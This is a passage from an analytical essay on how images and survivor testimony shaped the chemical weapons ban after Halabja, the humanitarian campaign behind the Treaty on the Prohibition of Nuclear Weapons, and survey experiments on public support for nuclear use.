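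The best-known photograph from Halabja shows a man named Omar Khawar lying dead with a baby in his arms. Several people photographed the scene. The Turkish photographer Ramazan Öztürk's version is known as "Silent Witness", according to Rudaw's *Halabja*. The Iranian photographer Ahmad Natiqi recalled thinking that the child looked as if it was having a sweet dream (PUKmedia, *What does the photographer of Omar Khawar photo say about his photo?*, 2021). A British reporter who walked through the town saw no wounds or blood on the bodies. The picture may be powerful partly because the gas killed Khawar without disfiguring him, so anyone could see that he had died trying to protect a child.

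### Who was to blame

The London *Times* put Halabja on its front page on 22 March, while the *New York Times* put its story on page 11. American television networks soon showed film of the bodies. The White House spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, then told reporters that everyone in the administration had seen the same reports. He called them horrible and said they should remind all countries why chemical warfare should be banned. His remarks are unusually direct evidence that the pictures reached people in government, who connected them with a ban.

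But photographs of the dead could not show who had gassed them. On 23 March the State Department said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons, and that Iran might have too. The same day the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated a report that blamed most of the casualties on a cyanide compound. The agency said Iraq had never used this compound but Iran had shown an interest in it. The doctors from Médecins sans Frontières also suspected cyanide, because the victims had blue cheeks and nails.

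The Trench's study shows why the case against Iran fails. Cyanide should have turned the victims red, and a high dose of sarin produces signs much like those the doctors saw. Samples collected in April contained no cyanide, and half of them pointed to a nerve agent. There is also hardly any evidence that Iran had the weapons, training and supply lines for an attack on this scale. Iraqi intelligence papers that Kurds seized in 1991 refer to "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja".

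Hiltermann (2008), in *Halabja*, argues that by then the American claim had caused enough confusion to delay a UN Security Council resolution for two months, and that the council went on to condemn both sides. Iraq refused to let UN investigators look into the gassing of Kurds. When the Security Council returned to the subject in August 1988, it found that gas attacks on Iranians had become more intense and frequent.

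The photographs did not protect other Kurds either. Soon after Halabja, Iraq began the Anfal, a five-month campaign against the Kurdish countryside, and used gas on the first day of each stage. Hiltermann writes that news of Halabja had spread quickly through Kurdistan and broken the rebels' morale, which made the campaign easier. The attack gave people abroad a reason to ban gas, but it also showed the Iraqi government that gas worked.

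Fifteen years later Halabja became politically useful in Washington. The Nation's *An Inconvenient Truth* recalls that President George W. Bush repeatedly said Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had "gassed his own people". The United States had leaned towards Iraq in 1988 but wanted Saddam gone by 2003. That change in American interests explains Washington's different response much better than the improved evidence of what had happened to the town.

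### The Paris conference

In September 1988 President Ronald Reagan proposed an international conference on chemical weapons, and France agreed to host it. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide prepared by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, during the treaty talks, gives several reasons for the conference. Iraq's repeated use of gas had weakened the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using it in war. Governments also feared that chemical weapons would spread, and the talks on a complete ban were going slowly. The outcry over Halabja added to the concern about the Protocol, but so did years of gas attacks on Iranian soldiers.

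Delegates from 149 states met in Paris from 7 to 11 January 1989. The organisers had agreed beforehand not to put Iraq on trial there, so that all the important countries would come. The final declaration, sent to Geneva with Morel's *Letter dated 27 January 1989 from the Representative of France*, condemns the use of chemical weapons, expresses concern at "recent violations" and calls for a treaty at the earliest date. It mentions neither Iraq nor Halabja.

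The hardest bargaining in Paris was about Israel. H. Allen Holmes, the chief American negotiator, described it in an oral history interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Several Middle Eastern governments refused to accept the wording on chemical weapons unless Israel promised not to use nuclear ones. Negotiators from about 20 countries argued until four in the morning before agreeing on a text without that promise.

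The conference led eleven more states to join the Geneva Protocol, and many to declare for the first time that they had no chemical weapons. It did much less for the treaty. UNIDIR found no significant progress on any of the main political disputes in the 1989 talks, and many delegations thought the results unsatisfactory after the high hopes of Paris.

### Did the pictures cause the treaty?

Negotiators certainly knew about the pictures. In April 1988 the West German ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that was drafting the treaty, spoke of the "gruesome reports" from the war and then of the pictures. Holmes, in interviews that began in 1999, remembered "horrible photographs" and hearings at which Congress asked him what the government would do about chemical warfare. He also described the Paris conference as a response to Iraq's gas attacks, including Halabja. His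 memory was not perfect, since he credited the idea for the conference to France, while a statement from the time attributes it to Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988).

However, Holmes did not credit the photographs with the breakthrough in the negotiations, which concerned inspections. Governments had been discussing a ban since the late 1960s. Western governments insisted on inspections because a factory that makes nerve gas can look like one that makes ordinary chemicals, but the Soviet Union objected. In 1984 the United States proposed that no country could refuse an inspection of its government sites. When a Soviet negotiator eventually offered surprise inspections, Holmes thought he was joking. He changed his mind after reading a speech in which the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, denounced the "barbarism" of Soviet officials who still wanted to develop chemical weapons.

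UNIDIR dates the change in the Soviet position on inspections to 1987, a year before Halabja. That change quickly led to agreement on most of the procedures for checking that states destroyed their stockpiles. By the end of the 1988 session, some delegations felt that the talks had slowed down. If the photographs had strongly influenced the talks, the pace should have picked up that year.

American policy is also hard to reconcile with the photographs having had a strong effect. In September 1989, a year and a half after Halabja, the US government reportedly wanted to keep the right to make chemical weapons after the treaty took effect. It was replacing old stocks with binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the weapon is fired, and it feared the treaty would come before it could finish. In December, President George H. W. Bush reportedly offered to drop this demand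 as part of a bargain with the Soviet Union.

Two other developments probably mattered more than the photographs. The first came in September 1989, when representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly backed a ban for the first time. Their support mattered because inspectors would have to enter private factories, whose owners feared losing trade secrets. The second was the Gulf War of 1991, in which American and allied troops faced an army that had used gas for years. According to conference proceedings published by The Trench (2018), better relations between the superpowers had actually weakened the push for a worldwide ban, because each now worried less about the other's chemical weapons. The war revived that push and drove the talks to their conclusion, though Iraq apparently used no gas.

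Halabja may have contributed here too, since it was the best-known proof of what Iraq was prepared to do. But soldiers and their governments had good reason to fear Iraqi gas even without the photographs. In 1984, UN experts had confirmed its use against Iranians, and *Genesis and Historical Development*, from NACWC, India's authority for the convention, says this finding gave the negotiations new impetus.

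The Geneva conference approved the treaty in 1992, after 24 years of negotiations by The Independent's count. The photographs probably helped bring about the Paris conference and made it more embarrassing to oppose a ban. They may have led to the treaty somewhat sooner, but the record gives little reason to think the treaty depended on them.

### An older stigma

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price (1995) offers a different explanation of why gas provoked such a reaction. He asks why chemical weapons carry a moral stigma when so many other military inventions do not. He rejects the obvious answer, that they are especially cruel, because shells and machine guns also kill horribly and armies have come to treat them as normal.

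*Norms and Deterrence*, by Price and Tannenwald, gives the fullest history of the ban. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, though nobody had yet developed one. Delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in the First World War and argued that this was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces.

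After the First World War, the American and British chemical industries wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what gas could do in a future war, which frightened the public and strengthened the case for a ban. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Delegates accepted the ban because it seemed only to repeat earlier ones. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

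On this account, each ban made the next one look like established practice. But the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. In the 1920s, one senator had objected that it would force American soldiers to bayonet or shell enemies they could have blinded for an hour and disarmed.

The main rival explanation is that gas is not very useful and that armies fear retaliation. In the Second World War both sides threatened to answer gas with gas, and neither was well prepared to use it. Price and Tannenwald reply that armies were unprepared partly because of the stigma, much as Tannenwald argues about nuclear weapons in Korea. They also point out that the United States did not gas Japanese troops in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated in kind.

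Iraq is an awkward case for Price because it used gas for years despite the stigma. Price and Tannenwald look at how Iraq defended its conduct. It did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it said it supported the general rule and was only protecting its territory. Unlike Germany in the First World War, it never argued that gas was no worse than other weapons. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told an interviewer in July 1988 that people on "a civilized continent" might see the matter differently. Price and Tannenwald think this distinction between civilised and uncivilised peoples had long weakened the rule outside Europe. Italy, for example, gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s after declaring them uncivilised.

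Price gives images a part in this history, observing in BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas the way they got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs. Price (2013) notes in *The World's Red Line* that more than 100,000 casualties in Syria had not moved the United States to act, but a large gas attack in 2013 did. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

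### A rule ready for the pictures

Price's history helps explain why the Halabja photographs had any political effect. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons was already 63 years old. Within days the State Department called the attack a grave violation of the Protocol, and a *New York Times* editorial called it a war crime. Negotiators in Geneva also had a draft treaty that outraged governments could support. When the first photographs of atomic bomb victims reached Americans in 1945, no treaty dealt with atomic bombs. Officials feared that people would class the bomb with poison gas, which suggests they understood how useful an existing stigma could be to critics.

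An image of victims may therefore have the most effect when people already have a rule or stigma to apply to what it shows. Two cases cannot prove this, especially since Americans could condemn a foreign dictator for Halabja but had to condemn their own country for Hiroshima.

Hiltermann writes that in the Anfal campaign, during the same war, gas killed a few hundred people, while Iraqi troops took tens of thousands to the desert and executed them. The Paris conference dealt with the gas, but there was no comparable meeting about the executions. This may be because bullets are not stigmatized as gas is, but perhaps also because Iran could not fly photographers to the graves.

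## The humanitarian conferences and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, unlike the victims of Halabja, had no treaty to appeal to, and most had died before governments seriously tried to write one. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people, in a campaign known as the humanitarian initiative. The campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017. The treaty came far too late to explain how the nuclear taboo began, but it is probably the best-documented case of survivors' testimony contributing to a law.

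### From deterrence to effects on people

Diplomats had mostly treated nuclear weapons as a matter between the states that owned them. They discussed who could deter whom and how many warheads that took. Officials and strategists were the people qualified to judge those questions, and survivors had little to add to them.

The organisers of the conferences asked what would happen if a nuclear weapon exploded, and whether anyone could help the injured. Doctors, relief workers and survivors know more about that than most strategists do. The answer also mattered to countries without nuclear weapons, because fallout crosses borders. In *Paving the way for an international ban on nuclear weapons*, Article 36, a British campaign group that wanted a ban, describes the change in focus as a move from national security and deterrence to an "unacceptable humanitarian threat".

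Chin and colleagues trace this approach to the campaigns that led to bans on landmines in 1997 and on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, in 2008. Those campaigners talked much more about people who had lost limbs, often in peacetime, than about the weapons' military value. Governments wrote both treaties without waiting for the United States, Russia or China, and included duties to help victims and clear contaminated land. Many of the same governments then turned to nuclear weapons. In April 2010 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which looks after the laws of war, urged states to consider these weapons' effects on people. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, brought survivors of the bombings and of nuclear tests to speak.

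Landmines and nuclear weapons are only partly comparable. Mines were maiming people every week while diplomats negotiated, and most armies could do without them. Nuclear weapons had killed nobody in war since 1945, and the governments that keep them credit deterrence for this.

### Oslo, 2013

Delegations from 127 states met in Oslo on 4 and 5 March 2013. Of the nuclear powers, India and Pakistan came, but the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stayed away. They said the conference would "divert discussion and focus" from existing forums. Fihn and Acheson were both campaigners for a ban, but in *Conference report* they fairly point out that one of these forums, the Conference on Disarmament, had gone more than 15 years without agreeing even on a programme of work.

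The main finding, about medical care, was that no state or international body was likely to be able to cope adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion, and that it might not be possible to build the capacity to do so (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons*, 2013). The Red Cross and the UN agencies said the same about themselves. Schmitt's *Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Use Discussed* attributes this conclusion to 127 countries, but the Norwegian chair drew it from the discussion, and the delegates did not vote on it.

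Medical help fails after a nuclear attack because the bomb also hits the hospitals and their staff. In Hiroshima, by Hersey's count, 1,654 of the city's 1,780 nurses were dead or too badly hurt to work. In IPPNW's *Nuclear preparedness?* (2013), ICAN's Akira Kawasaki argues from the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that no meaningful relief would be possible today. Other speakers in Oslo combined the records from 1945 with simulations of new attacks and with evidence from the reactor accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

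Past attacks are a good guide to how medical care would fare in a future one, because most modern weapons are much more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and modern cities still have their hospitals near where people live. The conclusion that care would be inadequate is weaker for a single small bomb, because help could come from the undamaged rest of the country. "Adequate" is also a vague standard, since a response can be far from adequate and still save thousands of lives.

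Survivors took part in Oslo as experts as well as witnesses. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bombing, presented research from 1995 in which survivors still had post-traumatic stress disorder 50 years after the bombing, along with health, money and family problems. Terumi Tanaka, then secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo, told his own story.

### Nayarit and Vienna, 2014

The second conference, in the Mexican state of Nayarit in February 2014, drew 146 states and gave survivors a whole session. One of the speakers was a teenage girl whom Chin and colleagues describe as affected by "third-generation consequences". She could speak about growing up in a survivor's family, but her testimony was not good evidence of inherited radiation damage, because decades of research on survivors' children have not clearly shown any.

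The chair's summary, *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), covers accidental as well as deliberate explosions, and their effects on climate and food supplies. Accidents matter to the argument because fear of retaliation can deter a government from ordering an attack, but it can't prevent a warning system from failing or a bomb from being dropped by accident. Researchers from Chatham House spoke at the conference in Nayarit, and that April the think tank published a list of 13 occasions since 1962 when someone nearly used nuclear weapons by mistake or misjudgement.

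The research on food supplies covers effects well beyond anything recorded in 1945. In computer models, smoke from burning cities dims the sun and ruins harvests far from the war. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) estimated in 2013 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could put two billion people at risk of starvation. Survivors could tell delegates that a nuclear attack was real and that its effects lasted a lifetime, but delegates had to rely on models for the famine estimate because no one has lived through a nuclear famine.

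The two kinds of evidence complemented each other. The testimony came from identifiable people, but it covered only two cities and a weapon that was by then obsolete. The models covered a possible war but couldn't identify any of its victims. I know of no measurement of how much the two together influenced delegates compared with either alone.

According to Acheson, Fihn and Harrison's *Report from the Nayarit Conference*, the Mexican chair, Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo, called Nayarit "a point of no return" and wanted a binding agreement by the 70th anniversary of the bombings, in August 2015. He also argued, according to Article 36's *Nayarit*, that in the past states had eliminated weapons after outlawing them. That is true of chemical weapons, but the two largest owners joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspectors watched the destruction.

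158 states took part in the third conference, held in Vienna in December 2014. The United States attended for the first time, as the Arms Control Association's *Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons Conference in Vienna* notes, and Britain also attended. Setsuko Thurlow, then 82, asked governments to start negotiating a ban. Fihn and Acheson had named 15 countries that called for one in Oslo, and less than two years later Global Issues' *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014) counted 44 in Vienna, still little more than a quarter of the states present.

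Austria ended the meeting with its own pledge to "stigmatise, prohibit, and eliminate nuclear weapons", which the European Leadership Network quotes. Other governments endorsed it, and in May 2015 it became the Humanitarian Pledge, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*. The order of the verbs matches the supporters' strategy. They did not expect the nuclear powers to sign a ban, but hoped that it would first make the weapons shameful.

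### The 2017 treaty

In October 2016 Toshiki Fujimori of Hidankyo spoke at the United Nations and handed over 564,240 signatures. Later that month a large majority of states voted to open negotiations, but Japan voted against. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that had taken part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

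The treaty's members may not develop, test, make, possess, stockpile or use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them. This goes much further than the taboo, which covers only first use.

The treaty's preamble mentions the hibakusha twice, first for their "unacceptable suffering" and then among the people and groups who have worked for abolition. Chin and colleagues quote Magnus Løvold, a Red Cross adviser on arms policy, who finds it hard to imagine the treaty without the survivors' persistence. He may well be right, but persistence was not enough on its own, since Hidankyo had petitioned the United Nations for a ban treaty in 1975, 42 years before one was adopted. By the 2010s, disarmament talks had been stuck for so long that many governments were ready to go ahead without the nuclear powers, and they could follow the example of the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

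The treaty also deals with harm already done. Under Article 6, each member must give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction whom nuclear use or testing has harmed, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. The first duty therefore falls on countries such as Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs. Article 7 makes members that have used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for helping the countries they harmed, but none of the states that ran the big test programmes has joined. Other members must help if they are in a position to, which in practice leaves much to their goodwill.

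### Critics and supporters

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France said they never intended to join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban that ignored the reasons for deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon.

Evidence about victims does little to rebut this argument, because its defenders already accept that evidence. In the UK government's *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference* (2014), the British ambassador agreed that nuclear use could have devastating humanitarian consequences. A believer in deterrence can go further and argue that the weapons prevent war because everybody knows what they do to people. Refuting that requires showing that deterrence will eventually fail, by accident or otherwise, and the near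 misses bear on this much more directly than testimony.

Critics also say that the pressure is one-sided, because campaigners can embarrass a government in London or Paris but hardly one in Pyongyang. Japan boycotted the negotiations in March 2017, saying that a treaty without the nuclear powers was unlikely to lead to the elimination of nuclear weapons. Japan and other American allies also claimed that the ban might weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty is in trouble, with three review conferences in a row ending without agreement, but the first of these failures came in 2015, before the ban existed.

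Supporters reply that a stigma can influence governments that never sign. The United States did not join the landmine treaty, yet for many years it used almost no landmines. Supporters also expect investors to drop companies that make outlawed weapons. In January 2018 ABP, the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, announced that it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons. Finally, the ban closes what Acheson, in *Filling the gap*, and other campaigners call a gap in the law, since earlier treaties had outlawed biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones.

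The legal reply holds for the states that have joined, but a treaty does not bind states that refuse to join. The money matters less than it did for landmines, because governments pay for nuclear weapons and can find other contractors and lenders. The landmine precedent has also weakened. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty. Their decision suggests that even a successful stigma can give way when governments feel threatened.

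### Can arguments about the treaty change minds?

*Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports a survey experiment on what could turn Americans, who largely favour nuclear disarmament, against the treaty. Some of the 1,219 American respondents read objections of the kind the US government makes, and others learned that people like them disapproved of the treaty. Messages like these could reduce support.

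The same three researchers had already surveyed 1,333 people in Japan. In *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), they found that about 75% of respondents supported the treaty and 17.7% opposed it. Hostile arguments did not turn the majority against it. This may be because the Japanese have heard so much from survivors, but the experiment can't show this because it did not vary what people had heard from them.

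The Japanese government boycotts the treaty anyway, probably in part because few people base their vote on the issue. Respondents can support a treaty in a survey without giving anything up.

Both experiments mainly tested arguments against the ban, so they provide little evidence on whether testimony initially persuades people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read a survivor's account, a famine forecast, both or neither, and then giving everyone the case for deterrence.

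### The first Review Conference

The treaty's first Review Conference took place in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Only about 25 states had joined in the six years since the fiftieth ratification. Sweden, which voted for the treaty in 2017, never signed it and joined NATO in 2024.

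Another 46 countries came as observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting (Daily Sitka Sentinel, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026). The parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). In the declaration, they criticized "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also warned that artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on nuclear states to keep the weapons under human control.

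The most practical result was a UN-managed programme for people harmed by the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945. It will match affected communities with offers of help from governments and other donors. The parties put off creating a trust fund, so the programme has no guaranteed funding.

Melissa Parke, the head of ICAN, told reporters that the conference had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its test veterans the week before, and France had just extended its compensation law for test victims. Parke said both governments knew that the treatment of people harmed by the tests was a key issue for the conference. The timing is consistent with her claim, but veterans and islanders had pressed both governments for decades, and neither step affects the weapons.

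Thurlow told the delegates about her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child, who begged for water until they died. She also called nuclear deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion" (*Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*). Hidankyo's Jiro Hamasumi said the bombs had denied people the chance "to live as humans" and called the nuclear powers' expansion of their arsenals "absolutely unacceptable" (*Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition*).

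The conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo, challenged deterrence more directly. He said it defied belief that states could keep nuclear weapons forever without anyone using them, deliberately or by accident. He comes from South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them.

Japan did not even send an observer. *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks* (2026) reports that, on the eve of the conference, Thurlow said the Japanese government "isn't trying to listen" to survivors or citizens and had left her with "nothing but disappointment and anger".

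## Polls and survey experiments on the use of nuclear weapons

Gallup interviewed Americans face to face just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and 85% approved of them (Tannenwald gives 86%). Approval had fallen to 53% by 1990, and it stayed between 53% and 59% in four more Gallup polls up to 2005. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) compares this series with a survey of 5,044 adults in June 2025. In that survey, 35% said the bombings were justified, 31% said they were not, and 33% were not sure.

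The newest figure makes the recent change look larger than it was. In 2015, 56% told Pew that the bombings were justified and 34% that they were not, but Pew did that survey by telephone and did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought the bombings were justified fell from 62% in 2015 to 53% ten years later.

The big fall came between 1945 and 1990. The series has no polls from between those years, so it can't show whether opinion turned soon after Hersey's article, for example, or only during the fallout scare. Sympathy for the victims may not be the main reason. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, point out that Japan has become a close ally and that wartime hatreds have faded, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. People can also regret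 what Truman did and still want a president to do the same in a new war.

### Putting a price on restraint

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test how much Americans would give up to avoid using nuclear weapons. Willingness to use them rose dramatically when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Those who still objected seemed mostly afraid of setting a precedent that other countries might follow against the United States or its allies. The researchers concluded that the public's aversion is weak and has few features of a taboo. Sagan had earlier given fear of precedent as a reason to call non-use a tradition.

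In 2015 Sagan and Valentino tried to recreate Truman's choice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes their scenario, in which Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can invade, which would probably kill another 20,000, or bomb a major Iranian city. Each respondent read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional raid that would kill 100,000.

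The results, published in 2017, were evidence against a strong public taboo. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56% preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. On a separate question, 60% approved of a nuclear strike whether it killed 100,000 people or 2 million, according to *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. Sagan and Valentino wrote that "public opinion is unlikely to be a serious constraint on any president" considering nuclear use in wartime, as quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*.

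The conventional raid drew more support, 67%, although it killed the same number of civilians as the smaller nuclear strike. The difference of 11 percentage points roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" itself mattered. It put some people off, but too few to change the majority. Most respondents accepted the deliberate killing of 100,000 civilians, so the study is at least as discouraging about the protection of civilians as about the nuclear taboo.

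*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger version of the Iran experiment, with 2,957 Americans surveyed online in the autumn of 2024. In the story they read, the United States is certain to win the ground war, but different groups were given different estimates of how many more American troops would die before it did. When the story did not mention troop deaths, 13.8% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 14.8% preferred one that would kill 2 million. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. With 40,000 American lives at risk, support rose to 50% for the smaller strike and 35.9% for the larger.

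When troop losses were low, support for the bombing was almost the same whether it killed 100,000 civilians or 2 million. The researchers attribute this partly to psychic numbing. When troop losses were higher, support for the two strikes differed, apparently because some respondents considered the ratio of foreign to American deaths. One thought 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was "ok" but 2 million was too many.

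The same results also give some support to the idea of a taboo. About 70% of all choices were for continuing the ground war, and neither strike won more than half the respondents, even with 40,000 American lives at stake. This doesn't show that Americans have become more reluctant since 2015, when support was 56% with only 20,000 lives at risk in the story, because the samples differ. The newer study used a paid online panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

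The study also shows that people's opinions about 1945 are a poor guide to whether they would support a nuclear strike in a new war. In Pew's survey, 51% of men and 20% of women called the atomic bombings justified. In the Iran experiment, women were more willing than men to choose the nuclear strike in all ten versions that gave a number of American deaths and said the strike would prevent them all. Men were more willing when the story left out troop deaths. The researchers infer that women cared more about protecting the troops.

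Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), asked whether Americans are unusual. They surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel about a terrorist group in Libya that was preparing a chemical attack on the respondents' own capital. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes one version, in which a conventional strike has a 45% chance of destroying the target and a nuclear strike has a 90% chance. Either strike would kill 2,700 people, and the chemical attack would kill an estimated 3,000.

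If the attack goes ahead whenever the strike fails, the conventional option leads to about 4,350 deaths on average and the nuclear option to about 3,000. Anyone who only counts lives should therefore prefer the nuclear strike. Someone who refuses it must object to the weapon itself or worry about the later consequences of using it. That makes the scenario a fairly clean test of stigma, but an odd one, because survivors describe how much worse a nuclear weapon is for the people under it.

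Dill and colleagues found that a majority or near majority in each of four countries, Israel, France, the United States and Britain, supported nuclear use when it was more effective. Israelis were the most willing, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. Support fell in all four countries as civilian deaths rose. Dill and colleagues conclude that flat prohibitions do little to shape opinion and that people mostly weigh consequences.

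### Telling people what the weapon does

If people weigh consequences, their beliefs about those consequences matter. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) comes closest to directly testing the claim about survivors. In 2018, Koch and Wells worked with the polling firm YouGov to tell a representative sample of Americans about an enemy country trying to build nuclear weapons, which might one day threaten the United States. In the scenario, the military could destroy the weapons facility with a nuclear or conventional strike.

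One group read only that. A second group also read what each kind of strike would do to the buildings and surroundings of the attacked city, and a third read what each would do to the people there. Everyone then said which strike they would prefer if they had to choose, and whether they would approve if the president chose the nuclear strike, regardless of their own choice.

| | No description | Description of harm to civilians |
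|---|---|---|
| Chose the nuclear strike | 22% | 14% |
| Would approve of the president's nuclear strike | 67% | 35% |

The same description lowered support for the nuclear strike by 8 points and approval of the president's decision by 32. The difference is partly because 78% of the group without a description had already chosen the conventional strike, which left few supporters of the nuclear strike to persuade. The two effects are closer in proportion, since the description reduced support for the nuclear strike by more than a third and approval of the president's decision by nearly half.

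The questions also measure different things. Without the description, at least 45% of people would have approved of a nuclear strike they had not chosen themselves. With it, at least 21% would have. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022), a summary of the full study, suggests that people rally behind a president in a crisis. Going along with somebody else's decision takes less conviction than making it, and the description seems to have worked best on people who were only going along.

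Some respondents also had the facts wrong. One chose the nuclear strike so that people would "not suffer", unlike the victims of a missile attack. This is close to what General Groves had told the Senate about radiation in 1945, and Koch and Wells think he was right to worry about how much Americans knew. The description of burns and radiation sickness may have changed minds by correcting that mistake as well as by arousing pity, and survivors' testimony can do both.

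Pity played a part, since people who read about the human harm felt more sympathy for civilians in the attacked country and were less likely to hold them responsible for their government's actions. But the description also seems to have made some readers think about what a nuclear attack would do to their own country. In a second experiment, an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also lowered support for using nuclear weapons. Koch and Wells therefore have evidence for both moral restraint and self-interest, and they conclude that if a taboo exists, it is fragile.

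The study supports the third link in the causal claim, that what people see and hear affects how they judge. However, the treatment was a written passage, with no photographs or survivor testimony. The study measured opinion immediately afterward, so the effect might have faded within a week. Participants also saw no counterargument, whereas in a real crisis a government that wanted to use the weapon would make its case.

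In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) gave Americans arguments against nuclear use, about its legality, its military value and the precedent it would set, and then gave them strong counter-arguments. Most of the arguments had modest effects that the counter-arguments could reverse. The warning that America's enemies might follow its example reduced support for nuclear use the most, and according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, it still reduced support after people had heard the other side. Legal and moral arguments had much less effect. A description of burned civilians is not quite a moral argument and might hold up better, but Koch and Wells did not test it against counter-arguments.

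### The missing experiment on testimony and photographs

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which people were randomly assigned to hear a survivor or look at photographs of victims, then asked whether they would support a nuclear strike. This is surprising because the Nobel citation and many campaigners attribute so much influence to testimony.

The closest study of live testimony is by Takashi (2018), who in 2014 and 2015 observed Hibakusha Stories, an American organisation that brings survivors into high schools. The speakers included Lee Jong-gun, a Korean survivor who visited a New York school in 2015. Takashi analysed survey answers from 1,014 students, but the study seems to have had no randomly chosen comparison group who did not hear a survivor. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the testimony from the influence of the teachers who invited the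 speakers, or from the students' wish to be polite about a survivor's suffering.

*Findings From An Educational Survey About Nuclear Disarmament* describes a small randomised survey that Becca Faber, an intern at the Ikeda Center, an American peace institute, ran in the summer of 2026. Some of the 172 respondents first read humanitarian and historical information, others read about today's arsenals, and the rest read nothing. The information made almost no difference. Readers of the humanitarian material thought abolition slightly more likely, but this could easily be chance. With so few people in each group, the survey could have detected only a large effect. Many respondents also already favoured a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which left little room for persuasion.

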